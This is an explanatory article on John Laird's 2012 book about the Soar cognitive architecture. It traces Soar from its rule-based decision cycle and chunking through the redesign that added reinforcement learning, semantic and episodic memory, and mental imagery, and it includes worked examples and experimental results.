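# John Laird's "The Soar Cognitive Architecture" (2012) and the redesign of Soar

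## Soar from 1982 to 2002: one long-term memory and one way of learning

Soar is a computer program meant to provide the parts of a general intelligent agent that stay the same whatever the agent is doing: its memories, its way of deciding and its way of learning. The main reference on it is *The Soar Cognitive Architecture* by John Laird, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and one of Soar's three original developers. MIT Press published the 390-page book in April 2012, and the 2019 paperback lists nine contributors besides Laird. For about its first twenty years, Soar kept all its long-term knowledge in one memory and learned in one way. The book documents a redesign that added reinforcement learning, separate memories for facts and for experiences, mental imagery and a model of emotion. The redesigned Soar keeps most of the older version, which this section describes.

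Researchers call a program of this kind a cognitive architecture, meaning an agent's fixed memories and processes but not the knowledge it holds. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, compare it to a word processor, which offers the same commands whether the user is writing a letter or a textbook. Like a word processor, an architecture does nothing until someone gives it content. A Soar agent that flies a simulated aircraft and one that does subtraction run the same program but have different knowledge.

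### From the Logic Theorist to Soar

A draft first chapter for a book on Soar, included in Laird's *Research in Architectural Approaches* (2005), traces Soar back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 was, in Laird's account, the first running AI program. In the 1960s they and their colleagues built the General Problem Solver. Programs were usually written for a single problem, but this one could solve about a dozen, given a formal description of each problem and of how each step related to the goal. Its only method was means-ends analysis, which looks for steps that reduce the difference between the present situation and the goal. Newell and Simon then turned to if-then rules to write down the knowledge used in solving problems.

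As Newell's student in the early 1980s, Laird wanted a program that would use whatever method its knowledge of a task made possible. He combined Newell and Simon's search through possible situations with rules that controlled the search. Paul Rosenbloom, another of Newell's students, had an experimental rule system for studying learning, and Laird built the first Soar on top of it. The name stood for "state, operator and result". The program was running by mid-1982, according to Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom's paper *Soar* (1987). Within a few years, it gained the learning mechanism Rosenbloom had worked on for his doctoral thesis.

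### The decision cycle

Soar treats every task as moving from one state to another by applying operators. A state describes the current situation, and an operator is an internal or external action that changes it. In a toy example from the Soar manual, three blocks (A, B and C) sit on a table, and the goal is to build a tower with C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top. Each operator moves one block. Six moves are possible at the start, since each block can go onto either of the other two.

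Soar keeps the description of the situation in working memory, a short-term store of small symbolic statements such as "B is on the table". Its long-term knowledge sits in procedural memory as production rules, if-then units that act when their conditions match working memory. Everything then happens in a repeating cycle, which Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, sets out phase by phase:

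1. Input. New data from perception enter working memory. For a robot these would include the positions of the blocks.
2. Elaboration. Rules add whatever follows from the description. In the blocks world, one rule marks a block as "clear" if nothing stands on it.
3. Proposal and evaluation. A rule that matches a clear block and a clear destination proposes moving the one onto the other. It matches six times, so it produces six operators, each with a preference marking it as acceptable. Other rules may add further preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another, or that one is best, worst or out of the question.
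4. Selection. Once no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure works through the preferences and tries to settle on a single operator.
5. Application. Rules that match the selected operator carry it out, by changing working memory or by creating a motor command.
6. Output. Any commands go to the motor system, and the cycle begins again.

Elaboration, proposal and evaluation form a single phase, in which rules fire in waves as the additions of one wave satisfy the conditions of the next. What these rules add lasts only as long as their conditions hold. If someone puts a cup on block C, every proposal to move something onto C disappears. Changes made in the application phase have to persist after their conditions stop holding. For example, block C must be clear before block B can be moved from the table onto it, and it is no longer clear after the move, so the move would be undone if its effect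 depended on that condition.

The selection procedure is a series of filters. It first throws out operators that some rule has prohibited or rejected, then any that are worse than another candidate. If some of the remainder have a "best" preference, only those go forward; operators marked "worst" drop out unless nothing else is left. A sole survivor wins. If several survive and the rules have declared them all indifferent, Soar picks among them, by default at random. (A "require" preference overrides all of this.)

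Most rule-based systems fire one rule at a time, so choosing a rule means choosing an action. In *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2008) objects that such a system has very little information for this choice: the rule's conditions, the data they matched and perhaps a numerical score. Soar instead fires all matching rules at once and chooses among operators. Its rules work as a memory, each retrieving something relevant to the present situation, so there is no reason to make one wait for another. Operators have to compete because actions can exclude one another, as when a robot with one arm can move only one block at a time. Soar chooses an operator after every relevant rule has fired, and a programmer or a learning mechanism can add another consideration without changing the existing rules.

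In the 1980s, Soar's cycle alternated between just two phases, elaboration and decision, and Soar chose states and whole sets of operators by the same kind of vote.

### An impasse, a substate and a new rule

The manual's blocks-world program marks all six opening moves as indifferent, so Soar picks one at random. Without those preferences, Soar would have no basis for choosing among the six acceptable moves. Soar's developers call this kind of impasse a tie. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator but has no rules that apply it. Agents use this last kind to break large tasks into smaller ones. For example, a robot might select "fetch the cup", which no single rule can carry out, and then work out how to do it using simpler operators.

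Soar responds to any impasse by creating a substate, a temporary workspace linked to the original state. The same decision cycle runs there to find the missing knowledge. For the tie among the block moves, each operator in the substate evaluates one move, such as moving B onto C or A onto B. The agent copies the situation, makes the move in the copy and looks ahead from there. Moving B onto C leaves one more move to the goal. Moving B onto A leaves two, and each of the other four leaves three, because the agent has to undo the move before it can start the tower. The evaluation becomes a preference, attached to the original state, that moving B onto C is best, which breaks the tie. Soar selects the move and deletes the substate, keeping only the result.

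None of this requires a planning module. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1989) describes 55 default rules that came with the program, 33 of which set up look-ahead as the standard response to a tie. The kind of search depends on what else the agent knows. If it can score intermediate situations, it moves towards the higher-scoring ones, but if it can recognise only the finished tower, it has to search until it finds one.

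Chunking is the learning that takes place when a substate produces a result. Soar keeps a record of which rules fired in the substate and what they matched. It starts from the rule that created the new preference and looks at the working-memory elements that satisfied its conditions. Elements that belong to the original state become conditions of a new rule. Elements that existed only in the substate, such as the imagined position of B on top of C, lead back to the rules that created them, and then to what those rules matched, until every line of the trace ends in the original state. For the blocks the outcome would be a rule roughly like this:

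> If the goal is a tower of A on B on C, and all three blocks are clear and on the table, and there is a proposal to move B onto C, then that move is best.

The new rule does not test the colour of the blocks, because no rule in the reasoning tested it. The next time the same situation comes up, the new rule fires with the others during evaluation and creates the preference before selection begins, so no tie occurs. Soar now retrieves in one step what it previously had to search for step by step.

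Rosenbloom and colleagues used multi-column subtraction to test how far such rules carry over to new problems. They gave Soar nine primitive operators, such as writing down a difference, borrowing and moving one column to the left, and proposed all nine in every state, so that the agent had to learn which to use when. It learned, for example, that borrowing is best when it is trying to write a difference and the bottom digit is larger than the top one. One or two such rules per operator were enough for Soar to solve every multi-column problem with a positive answer. This is impressive transfer from very little practice, but Soar had help. It could check only that each column had an answer, not that the answer was right, so the experimenters advised it which operators to evaluate first. It also still learned facts about particular digits one pair at a time.

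### Why one of everything

Soar in this period had, by design, one long-term memory, one decision procedure, one source of subgoals and one way of learning. Rosenbloom and colleagues list among their working assumptions that an architecture should have a small set of independent mechanisms, nearly all of which take part in all intelligent behaviour. Anyone who wanted a new capability first had to try to get it from the existing mechanisms, and could consider adding a mechanism only if that failed. Soar's developers hoped this restriction would reveal connections between abilities that people had studied separately. It does so in the blocks example, where planning and learning from practice both result from the way Soar responds to an impasse.

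In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell argued for explaining all behaviour with one set of mechanisms. As Lehman and colleagues explain it, psychology had found many regularities, such as how the time to point at a target depends on its size and distance, or how the time to recognise an item grows with the length of the list it came from. Specialists explained each regularity with its own small theory, which Newell called a microtheory. Nothing required these theories to fit together, even though a single mind produces all the behaviour. Newell used Soar as the book's worked example but acknowledged that it fell short in many ways.

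The results were good enough to keep the policy going for a long time. By 1989 versions of Soar had carried out more than 30 search methods, each produced by adding a little knowledge to the same architecture. The first large trial was R1-Soar, a partial rebuild, led by Rosenbloom, of an expert system called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation used R1, which had some 3,300 rules, to configure its computers. R1 relied on many special-case rules, while R1-Soar used more general knowledge of what configuring a computer involves. That made R1-Soar slow at first, but chunking compiled the slow reasoning into rules, and Laird reports that the system came close to R1's efficiency. Laird and colleagues estimated that it covered about a quarter of what R1 could do, and argued that they could extend it to the rest if the effort were worthwhile. The trial is fair evidence that general reasoning plus chunking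 can approach hand-built expertise, but weaker evidence that the approach works at larger scale.

In the late 1980s, researchers at the University of Michigan connected Soar to robots and a flight simulator. That work led to changes in how Soar kept its internal picture consistent with a changing world. A complete rewrite in C followed, which made the program about 20 times faster. In 1992, Laird and others began to build TacAir-Soar, a system of synthetic pilots for large military training exercises. The pilots flew missions on their own, took account of orders and events around them, and could work in teams with each other or with people in simulators. The system grew to over 8,000 rules. It ran in real time at that size, which was strong evidence that the decision cycle could cope with a large body of knowledge. It was weaker evidence about chunking, because the pilots' competence rested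 on existing military doctrine and tactics that developers had to encode.

### The 1995 critique

Psychologists were more critical. Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, examined both Newell's argument and Soar itself. They accepted that unified theories were possible, but argued that Newell had no adequate answer to the problems of psychology's grand theories of the 1930s, or to a newer problem that they called irrelevant specification. Programmers have to settle thousands of details before a program will run, and it is often unclear which details are claims about the mind and which only make the program work. Cooper and Shallice called Soar an impressive body of research, but found its methodological foundations insecure and the theory "ill specified", and concluded that it did not hold up as a unified theory under empirical testing.

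This criticism concerns the earlier Soar as psychology, not the usefulness of TacAir-Soar. The point about specification does apply to the engineering, however. In his 2005 draft, which is not a reply to Cooper and Shallice, Laird concedes that it is difficult to separate the architecture's contribution to a working system from the developer's, and he calls the evidence from hundreds of Soar systems "admittedly weak". He also narrows the psychological claim, stating that the aim is to match human capabilities without modelling reaction times and error rates in detail. Some of the 1995 objections therefore no longer apply to Soar, but this aim leaves out part of what Newell had wanted from it.

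Meanwhile, Soar's own developers, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), concluded in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* that the architecture adequately handled knowledge of how to act, but that facts and past episodes raised "significant questions", mainly because chunking was its only way to learn.

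## Reinforcement learning, semantic memory and episodic memory, added from 2002

In the redesign, Laird's group at Michigan gave Soar one long-term memory for facts and another for past episodes, both of which Soar's developers had found hard to handle in 1989. The group also gave Soar a way to learn from reward. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for part of this work. At the end of the DARPA-funded project, Laird (2006) reported in *Extending Learning in Soar* that all three additions were running and that each worked alongside chunking, although the memory for facts was the least developed.

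Rules still drive the decision cycle. As Laird explained in 2008, the new components influence decisions indirectly. What an agent retrieves from the new memories appears in working memory, where rules can match it like anything else. Reinforcement learning changes only the numbers that some rules attach to operators.

### Reinforcement learning

Soar's preferences were originally all symbolic. A rule could rank one operator above another but not specify by how much, so learning had no number to adjust. Robert Wray and Laird added numeric preferences in 2003. Suppose a robot is trying to pick up an object. One rule might give the operator "turn left" a value of 0.3 because the object lies to the left, and another might give it 0.2 because the object is close. Soar adds up the numbers from all the matching rules. The total, 0.5, is the operator's Q-value, an estimate of the reward that will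 follow from turning left, both immediate and later.

Soar uses the numbers only when the symbolic preferences leave more than one candidate. A developer can therefore write an ordinary rule that rejects any move leading to a collision, and let the robot learn by trial and error among the safe moves. Laird argued in 2022 that this makes learning faster and less risky.

Soar corrects its estimate after selecting the next operator. Its update rules include SARSA, named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

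> change = α × [r + γ × Q(next operator) − Q(current operator)]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the robot turns left, receives a reward of 0.16 and next selects an operator with an estimated value of 0.6. If the discount is 0.9, the target value for turning left is 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.70, while the current estimate is 0.5. The error is 0.20, and a learning rate of 0.1 makes the change 0.02. Soar divides this change evenly among the rules that contributed to the estimate, according to the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of its manual. The values of the two rules rise to 0.31 and 0.21, and the estimate for turning left rises to 0.52.

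An agent's learning speed depends on how general its rules are. The simplest design has a separate rule for every combination of situation and move, but a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares with four possible moves would need four million rules. A rule that tests only part of the situation applies in many places, so one experience improves the estimate in all of them. More specific rules can add corrections where the general one is wrong. Laird reported in 2008 that combining general and specific rules can greatly speed up learning.

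Laird gave two reasons why chunking could not do what reinforcement learning does. Chunking happens only after an impasse, while reward is relevant to every choice, including those Soar makes without difficulty. Chunking also only adds rules, whereas reinforcement learning changes the values in existing ones. The argument about impasses is stronger, because the version of Soar that Laird described in 2006 did learn from reward by adding rules. After each step, it built a new rule containing a numeric correction, which took effect when Soar summed the preferences. The drawback of this method is that procedural memory keeps growing.

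Chunking can supply the starting values. When turning and moving forward tie, the robot can look ahead and estimate a value for each. Chunking stores each estimate in a new rule, so reinforcement learning can start tuning from that estimate instead of from zero.

However, chunking relies on the same reasoning always producing the same result. Decisions based on numeric preferences are partly random, so a poor early choice could become a permanent rule. Soar therefore does not use chunking when the decisions in a substate depended on numeric preferences. In 2022, Laird described plans to relax this restriction once an agent has enough experience that the new rule is probably correct.

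The early evidence for reinforcement learning in Soar is thin. Laird's 2006 report mentions tests in various simple domains but gives no results. It also lists how to choose the rules' conditions among the most important open problems, since a rule with too many conditions applies in only one situation. Some later experiments used a model of emotion as a source of reward, and others used mental imagery to simplify what the agent had to learn.

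ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that John Anderson developed mainly to model human data, also learns from reward. Laird (2021), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, traces many of the differences to what each architecture selects. ACT-R selects a single rule, which has one number for its usefulness, and a reward updates that number for every rule that has fired since the previous reward. Soar selects an operator, which draws on several rules, so an agent can learn when to use the operator without relearning how to carry it out.

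ACT-R also adopts new rules more slowly. It builds a rule by merging two that fired in succession and gives it a low initial value, so it must learn the same rule repeatedly before using it in place of the original two. Soar uses a new rule immediately. This suits an agent that should not have to repeat a long search, but it is less like how people learn through practice. To model human learning closely, Soar researchers had to change the architecture so that it too needed several repetitions.

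### Semantic memory

Before the redesign, a Soar agent could remember a fact only as a rule. Suppose someone tells an agent that Ann Arbor is in Michigan. If the agent copies the sentence in a substate, chunking creates a rule with that sentence as a condition, so the agent can "remember" where Ann Arbor is only when someone has just told it. Soar's developers got around this with a technique they called data chunking. The agent assembled the answer from pieces it already had and used the sentence only to recognise the right combination, so the learned rule depended on the question alone.

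Laird accepted that data chunking worked but objected in 2008 that it was awkward. The agent needed prior knowledge of the kinds of structure it might have to assemble. It also had to interrupt its task and deliberately force an impasse, since otherwise there was nothing to chunk. The resulting rule fired only on an exact match, so a rule for answering "what is 2 plus 3?" could not be used to answer "what must I add to 2 to get 5?". These difficulties made data chunking hard to use in new domains, and Laird doubted that an intelligent agent would come to do it naturally.

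Semantic memory stores facts in the same form as working memory, as symbols linked by labelled relations. Keeping all these facts in working memory would be too slow, because matching rules takes longer as working memory grows. To retrieve a fact, the agent's rules put a partial description, called a cue, in a reserved part of working memory called a buffer. Soar searches for the best match and copies the whole concept into the buffer. A robot might search for a room that contains a rubbish bin and retrieve everything it has stored about that room, and it could find the same room later by a different feature. Agents can build up their facts as they go or start with an existing collection, such as the WordNet database of English words.

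The 2006 report tests this flexibility with arithmetic. The agent could initially count from 0 to 9 but had no addition facts, so it worked out 2 + 3 by counting up from 2 while also counting from 0 to 3. It solved 234 + 345 = 579 once, then 579 − 345 = 234 twice, and the researchers counted the decision cycles it needed each time.

| Learning in use | Addition | First subtraction | Second subtraction |
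|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking only | 72 | 72 | 9 |
| Semantic memory only | 72 | 33 | 33 |
| Both | 72 | 33 | 9 |

With chunking alone, having done addition did not help the agent subtract, because the learned rules produced sums and subtraction needed differences. With semantic memory, the agent could retrieve the stored fact that 4 + 5 = 9 by using 5 and 9 as the cue. Chunking was much better when the same problem came up again, since firing a rule takes less computation than retrieving a fact. With both, the agent retrieved the fact in a substate, and chunking compiled the retrieval into a rule.

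This small demonstration shows clearly what each mechanism contributes. The researchers used a single pair of problems, and the subtraction exactly reversed the addition, which is the best possible case for transfer. They also compared semantic memory with ordinary chunking, not with data chunking, the method that semantic memory replaced. The semantic memory they tested still required an exact match to the cue, and the improvement came from letting any part of a fact serve as the cue.

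Once a memory holds many facts, several may fit the same cue, and the 2006 version chose among them arbitrarily. Soar later adopted base-level activation from ACT-R, which favours facts that the agent has used recently or often:

> B = ln(Σ t^−d)

Each t is the time since one use of the fact, d sets how fast the effect of a use fades (commonly 0.5), and Σ means adding up the results for all uses. An agent might have two meanings for "bank". It used the financial one 4, 25 and 100 steps ago, which gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 and an activation of ln 0.8, or about −0.22. It used the riverside one once, one step ago, which gives 1 and an activation of 0. The riverside meaning wins because the agent used it more recently. If the agent uses neither for another 24 steps, the sums fall to about 0.42 for the financial meaning and 0.20 for the riverside one, with activations of about −0.86 and −1.61,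 and the financial meaning wins because the agent has used it more often.

This calculation doesn't account for what the agent is currently doing. Spreading activation, also from ACT-R, does so by boosting facts linked to the contents of working memory. If the agent is canoeing, the concept of a river passes some activation to the riverside meaning, so Soar may retrieve that meaning even though the agent has used the other more. Activation spreads only one link from the contents of the buffers in ACT-R, but it can spread several links in Soar, up to a limit set by a parameter.

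The Remote Associates Test, a standard puzzle in psychology, suits this mechanism. It gives people three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for one word that goes with all of them (here, "cheese"). The answer receives activation from all three words at once. Schatz, Jones and Laird (2022) used the test to model how people search their memories, in *Modeling the Remote Associates Test as Retrievals from Semantic Memory*. Laird cites a 2018 version of the model to support his view that base-level and spreading activation together capture human access to facts. The work moves Soar back towards the detailed psychology that Newell wanted from it.

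As of 2022, Soar still had no automatic way to learn facts, so an agent needed rules to specify what to store in semantic memory and when. ACT-R automatically stores a buffer's contents whenever the buffer clears. The difference probably has much to do with working memory. ACT-R's is a fixed set of small buffers, and agents hold intermediate results in long-term memory. Soar's has no size limit and may contain half-finished plans and imagined situations, few of which are facts worth keeping. The 2006 version did have an option to save everything in working memory on every cycle, so automatic storage was technically possible. Laird's report leaves open which facts an agent should keep and how it should update them when the world changes.

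### Episodic memory

An agent can know from semantic memory that the keys belong in the kitchen, but it needs a record of its own experience to recall where it last saw them. Nuxoll and Laird (2004), in *A Cognitive Model of Episodic Memory Integrated With a General Cognitive Architecture*, presented Soar's first two versions of such a record. The current version of Soar takes a snapshot of the main state, without any substates, at the end of every decision, so the agent does not have to decide what to remember.

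Laird considered episodic memory even harder to achieve with chunking than semantic memory. Chunking summarises the reasoning behind a result, but most moments of experience involve no result. Rules, which require an exact match, are also poorly suited to retrieving episodes, because the present is rarely identical to the past and the agent needs the closest episode available.

Very little usually changes between one decision and the next, so Soar stores only the changes. It keeps one record for each element that has ever been in working memory, listing the periods when it was there. Suppose a lamp was on during cycles 1–10 and 15–20, a door was open during cycles 8–18, and the agent searches for a time when both were true. Soar overlays the periods and finds matches in cycles 8–10 and 15–18. It chooses the most recent, cycle 18, and rebuilds the full snapshot from all the elements present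 then. If no episode contains everything in the cue, Soar returns the best match.

Soar puts the retrieved episode in its own buffer, which keeps the agent from confusing it with the present. The agent can then ask for the next or previous episode and replay an experience in order. A cue can also specify what should be absent, as in "When did we last not visit your parents for Thanksgiving?"

Andrew Nuxoll and Laird tested episodic memory in Eaters, a game similar to Pac-Man. An agent moves around a 16-by-16 grid, eating normal food worth 5 points and bonus food worth 10. Their agent started with no information about the value of the food or the effects of its moves. Before each move, it searched its memory once for each available direction, using that direction and its current view as the cue. Each search returned the most similar past situation and the change in score that had followed,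 and the agent picked the direction with the best remembered outcome. After 2,000 moves, five such agents predicted the immediate results of their actions with an average accuracy of about 90%.

Eaters is a hard test for retrieval, because the same features recur constantly and the agent's view changes almost completely with each step. The decisions are easy, though, since the agent has to learn little more than which food is worth more. Reinforcement learning could presumably do as well, but the report does not compare the two. The episodic memory had the advantage of containing nothing specific to Eaters, although the rules that built the cues did. Nuxoll and Laird make this generality their main argument in *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory* (2007). Programs that solve problems by recalling similar cases usually need a designer to decide what counts as a case, whereas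 Soar's memory records everything the same way for every task. An agent can use it to predict the effects of actions or to recall things now out of sight.

In the same experiment, storing a separate list of contents for each episode took up nearly four times as much computer memory as recording the periods when each element was present, and made the agent only slightly more accurate. The lists also preserved how active each element had been at the time, which Soar could use to give more weight to the important parts of an episode. When it records periods instead, Soar has to rely on the activation of elements in the cue. Laird wrote in 2008 that activation significantly improves retrieval, but Soar's manual refers only to initial evidence of an improvement in some tasks.

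A memory that never stops recording may eventually become too slow to use. Nate Derbinsky, Justin Li and Laird investigated this problem in two papers in 2012. *A Multi-Domain Evaluation of Scaling in a General Episodic Memory* tests whether agents can keep using the memory for hours or days in games, robotics, planning and language tasks. Its companion, *Algorithms for Scaling in a General Episodic Memory*, compares the existing search method with a new one, using more than 100 cues. The researchers set the maximum acceptable search time at 50 milliseconds, a standard already common in video games and robotics.

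In most tasks, the new method made little difference. The exception was a robot that explored a building of 100 offices and then patrolled it for the rest of a 12-hour run. The robot used one cue to find the last time it had been heading for doorway 5. These searches became slower because each new destination added another record relevant to the cue, while the episode itself receded further into the past. With the old method, the slowest searches passed the 50-millisecond limit before the run ended. With the new one, search times grew 3.6 times more slowly during exploration and 4.9 times more slowly on patrol. From this, Derbinsky and colleagues projected that the robot could store nearly 694 million episodes, or over three days of experience, before reaching the limit, compared with about 109 million produced in the run.

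Three days is a long run for a research program, but a household robot would have to run for much longer. In 2022, Laird described the same pattern, in which retrieving recent episodes takes constant time, but retrieving old ones slowly takes longer and storage keeps growing. Developers can reduce both retrieval time and storage by configuring Soar to ignore rapidly changing details such as raw sensor readings, but they then have to judge in advance what the agent will never need to recall.

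ACT-R stores both facts and experiences in a single long-term memory. An ACT-R agent can add times to the items it stores, but this takes extra reasoning and does not record the contents of all the buffers together. Laird nevertheless calls Soar's use of two memories the "least fundamental difference" between the architectures, which suggests that ACT-R could gain an episodic memory without much disruption. When ACT-R's retrieval buffer is empty, a sufficiently active memory can come up unprompted. In standard Soar, an agent recalls an experience only if one of its rules creates a cue, and spontaneous recall has so far been limited to experimental versions.

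## Mental imagery, spatial reasoning and emotion in the redesigned Soar

Mental imagery, another part of the redesign, lets a Soar agent reason with shapes, positions and pictures as well as symbols. Without it, an agent has to describe the world in statements such as "the can is on the box", even if it has semantic and episodic memory, because these hold the same kind of symbols as working memory. Numbers in such an agent only influence which operator or memory Soar selects.

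Laird nevertheless kept symbolic processing in control. In 2008, he argued that symbols are the most general representation and the easiest to combine into new structures, but that other representations can be much more efficient for some narrower tasks. Soar therefore treats imagery almost like a device outside the agent. Rules put commands in working memory, and the imagery system receives them in the output phase and returns its results as symbols in the input phase, so the decision cycle did not have to change. Some other architectures combine symbols and images in a single memory. Keeping them separate lets Soar use specialised methods for each, as Laird pointed out in 2022, but it requires an interface to pass information between them.

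### Symbols, coordinates and pictures

Scott Lathrop and Laird built the first version of the imagery system, which they called Soar Visual Imagery. Lathrop and Laird (2007), in *Towards Incorporating Visual Imagery into a Cognitive Architecture*, describe three ways of representing the same scene:

| Representation | A can on a box | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | The can is yellow and is on the box | General reasoning |
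| Quantitative spatial | The can has height 5 and radius 1 and is at (2, 1, 2); the box measures 10 by 6 by 4 and is at (0, 0, 0) | Distances, directions and movement |
| Picture-like | An array of coloured pixels | Details of shape, such as curves and enclosed spaces |

Each row is more specific than the one above it. The can could be "on the box" in many positions, so Soar has to choose a location, orientation and size before it can draw the picture.

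Symbols are poorly suited to some visual problems, such as working out which capital letters are symmetrical about a vertical axis (A, H, I, M, O, T, U, V, W, X and Y). An agent that has only symbols cannot do this unless someone has already encoded the relevant features of every letter. With imagery, an agent can draw each letter in pixels, flip it and compare the two pictures, and the same procedure works for any other shape.

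Lathrop and Laird compared their agent with the participants in an experiment by the psychologists Stephen Kosslyn and William Thompson. Participants heard a letter, pictured it as a capital and then heard a cue, such as "enclosed space" or "symmetry". They then judged whether the letter had that feature. For enclosed spaces, people took 604 milliseconds on average and the agent took 595. For symmetry, people took 778 and the agent 643.

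The close match on enclosed spaces is weak evidence that the agent works as people do, because Lathrop and Laird had scaled its computing times to make them comparable with the human ones. The mismatch on symmetry is more informative. People's times varied more between letters, with a standard deviation of 104 milliseconds, compared with 12 for the agent. Lathrop and Laird suggested that people have to keep rotating and redrawing a fading image, whereas their agent flips the whole letter in one step. They did not claim that the agent's methods for recognising features resembled human ones.

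### How an imagined collision reaches working memory

The spatial-visual system (SVS) grew out of this first version. Samuel Wintermute, also at Michigan, developed much of its spatial reasoning. One example in his *Imagery in Cognitive Architecture* (Wintermute, 2012) is an agent determining whether a car can get into a parking space without hitting a pillar.

1. SVS holds a scene made up of solid shapes with exact coordinates. Working memory contains only a label for each object and some simple relations between them, so the agent's rules have no access to the coordinates.
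2. The agent selects an operator for testing the route. A rule puts a command in working memory that refers to the car and the space by their labels, and Soar passes it to SVS.
3. SVS places an imagined car in the scene. From then on, it handles this car in exactly the same way as objects that came from perception.
4. A motion model drives the imagined car forward in small steps. At each step, it compares the direction the car is facing with the direction of the space, turns the wheels accordingly and calculates the car's new position.
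5. SVS checks whether the imagined car and the pillar overlap.
6. The answer enters working memory as a symbol. If there is a collision, the agent can reject the route and imagine another.

SVS can also create an object from a description. To find out whether a tree stands between two houses, an agent can ask for a line from one house to the other and check whether the line touches the tree.

At that stage, programmers wrote each motion model in C++, and a separate program for each task supplied the coordinates of the objects. Wintermute had not yet used the system on a real robot. His work shows how an agent can use spatial information but leaves open how it would obtain that information from a camera. Later Soar agents used SVS with robots. For example, when a robot arm moved in front of a block on a table, the agent used its knowledge of three-dimensional space to infer that the block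 was still there.

Researchers had usually defended imagery as a faster way to reach conclusions that symbols could also reach. Wintermute argued that it also provides information that the symbols do not contain. In *Representing Problems (and Plans) Using Imagery* (2009), he discusses how hard it is to describe a scene in a way that leaves out irrelevant detail but still distinguishes the situations that matter. This is especially hard for an agent that faces many different tasks, because its perception system cannot supply every relation that some future task will need. For example, "the car will hit the pillar if it takes this route" is a property of the present scene, but no general-purpose list of relations such as "on" and "left of" would include it. The agent can discover this property by imagining the car taking the route and then using an ordinary test for overlap.

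This argument relies on a 1991 conjecture by Kenneth Forbus and colleagues that no purely qualitative description of space is enough for every task. Nobody had found such a description when Wintermute was writing, which supports the conjecture without proving it.

### Imagery against symbols alone

Lathrop and Laird first compared the two approaches on a geometry problem, in which the agent had to prove that two triangles formed by four lines were congruent. One agent used only symbols and spent much of its time creating points and relations that the proof did not need. The other calculated the coordinates of the lines and inspected the resulting figure for the features it needed, which took less time and fewer rules. It used fewer rules partly because knowledge of geometry had been moved from the agent into the imagery system, where other tasks could also use it.

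Their next experiment required the agent to act on what it imagined. In *Extending Cognitive Architectures with Mental Imagery*, Lathrop and Laird (2009) simulated two robotic scouts that had to keep their commander informed about three approaching enemy vehicles. A Soar agent controlled the lead scout, and its teammate followed a script. Hills blocked the agent's view of its teammate, so the agent had to combine what it saw with messages about the teammate's position and sightings.

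The agent with imagery placed all the known vehicles on an imagined map. It worked out where the enemy might go next using rules that act directly on pixels, such as turning a grey pixel white if it is next to a black one. These rules marked pixels outwards from an enemy vehicle, avoiding obstacles, and then traced a path to the vehicle's probable destination. The agent then drew in what each scout could see, measured how much of the path was in view, and decided whether to turn itself or its teammate.

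The researchers compared this agent with one that had the same task knowledge but reasoned only with symbols. The baseline was a team that stayed in position and watched the area in front of it. A perfect report of the enemy's locations scored 1, and no information scored −1. The score for a vehicle was positive only if the reported position was within a 500-by-500-metre square around the real one. A team that followed two vehicles perfectly and missed the third would score (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

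On average over 30 trials, the agent with imagery provided more information after first contact, did so for longer and sent more reports. The agent with only symbols often turned the scouts too far or not far enough, so they missed important sightings. This is good evidence that imagery helped with a practical decision. But the size of the advantage depends on how well the researchers wrote the symbolic version, and better rules for estimating angles might have reduced it.

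### Learning from imagined outcomes

Wintermute combined imagery with reinforcement learning so that his agents could learn which actions to choose instead of following hand-written rules. In one task, the agent had to put three blocks on a row of five pedestals, with A to the left of B and B to the left of C. It earned 100 points for the correct order, minus 10 for every empty pedestal to the left of C, and lost 10 points for a wrong order. If it tried to put a block where it didn't fit, it lost 100 points and the attempt ended. The sizes of the blocks and the positions of the pedestals changed each time, so the agent could not just memorise a sequence of moves.

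Wintermute ran 25 trials of 10,000 attempts each. One agent knew only which block was on what. A second agent also imagined each possible move and added the predicted collisions to its description of the situation. The second agent learned faster and reached a better strategy. Both did better than an agent that moved at random.

A further agent learned much faster still. It used a method that Wintermute called ReLAI (Reinforcement Learning with Abstraction and Imagery), which judged a move only by its imagined outcome. For the first block, each of the five pedestals either has room or does not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. An agent that treats the predictions as part of the situation may have to learn a value for each of five moves in each situation, or 160 values. With ReLAI there are only ten outcomes to evaluate, because the block ends up on one of five pedestals with or without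 a collision.

Wintermute used the random agent to represent learning directly from screen pixels. He reasoned that such an agent would almost never see the same screen twice and so would learn nothing. This is true of an agent that stores a separate value for every screen, but a neural network can apply what it learns from one screen to similar ones. Wintermute explicitly left such methods out of his analysis. His results show that imagery helps an agent that learns separate values for distinct symbolic situations, but he did not compare imagery with modern methods that learn from pixels.

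He also used ReLAI in an arcade game, where the agent simulated its actions and checked for collisions. The method is certain to find the best strategy only if every prediction is correct, the reward depends only on the predicted outcome, and details missing from the symbolic description do not affect what happens later. The pedestal task breaks the last condition, because the pedestals keep their shape from one move to the next. Wintermute's *Using Imagery to Simplify Perceptual Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2010) reports that the method can be useful in complex tasks even when the conditions do not hold.

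In 2022, Laird described a plan by James Boggs, another Michigan researcher, for a single Soar agent that would learn to play Atari games by combining general knowledge about two-dimensional games, simple instructions and its own experience. The hypothesis was that the agent could learn orders of magnitude faster than systems that rely purely on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. The project, then at an early stage, required extending SVS to process the pixels on the screen and developing a language that agents could use to control what SVS extracted from them.

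Boggs had also built an agent that combines most of Soar's parts. The agent is told to imagine the word "WOW" and turn it upside down. SVS rotates the image and recognises "MOM", and semantic memory supplies the meaning. The agent is then asked when it last saw Mom's sister. It uses semantic memory to identify her and searches episodic memory for their last meeting.

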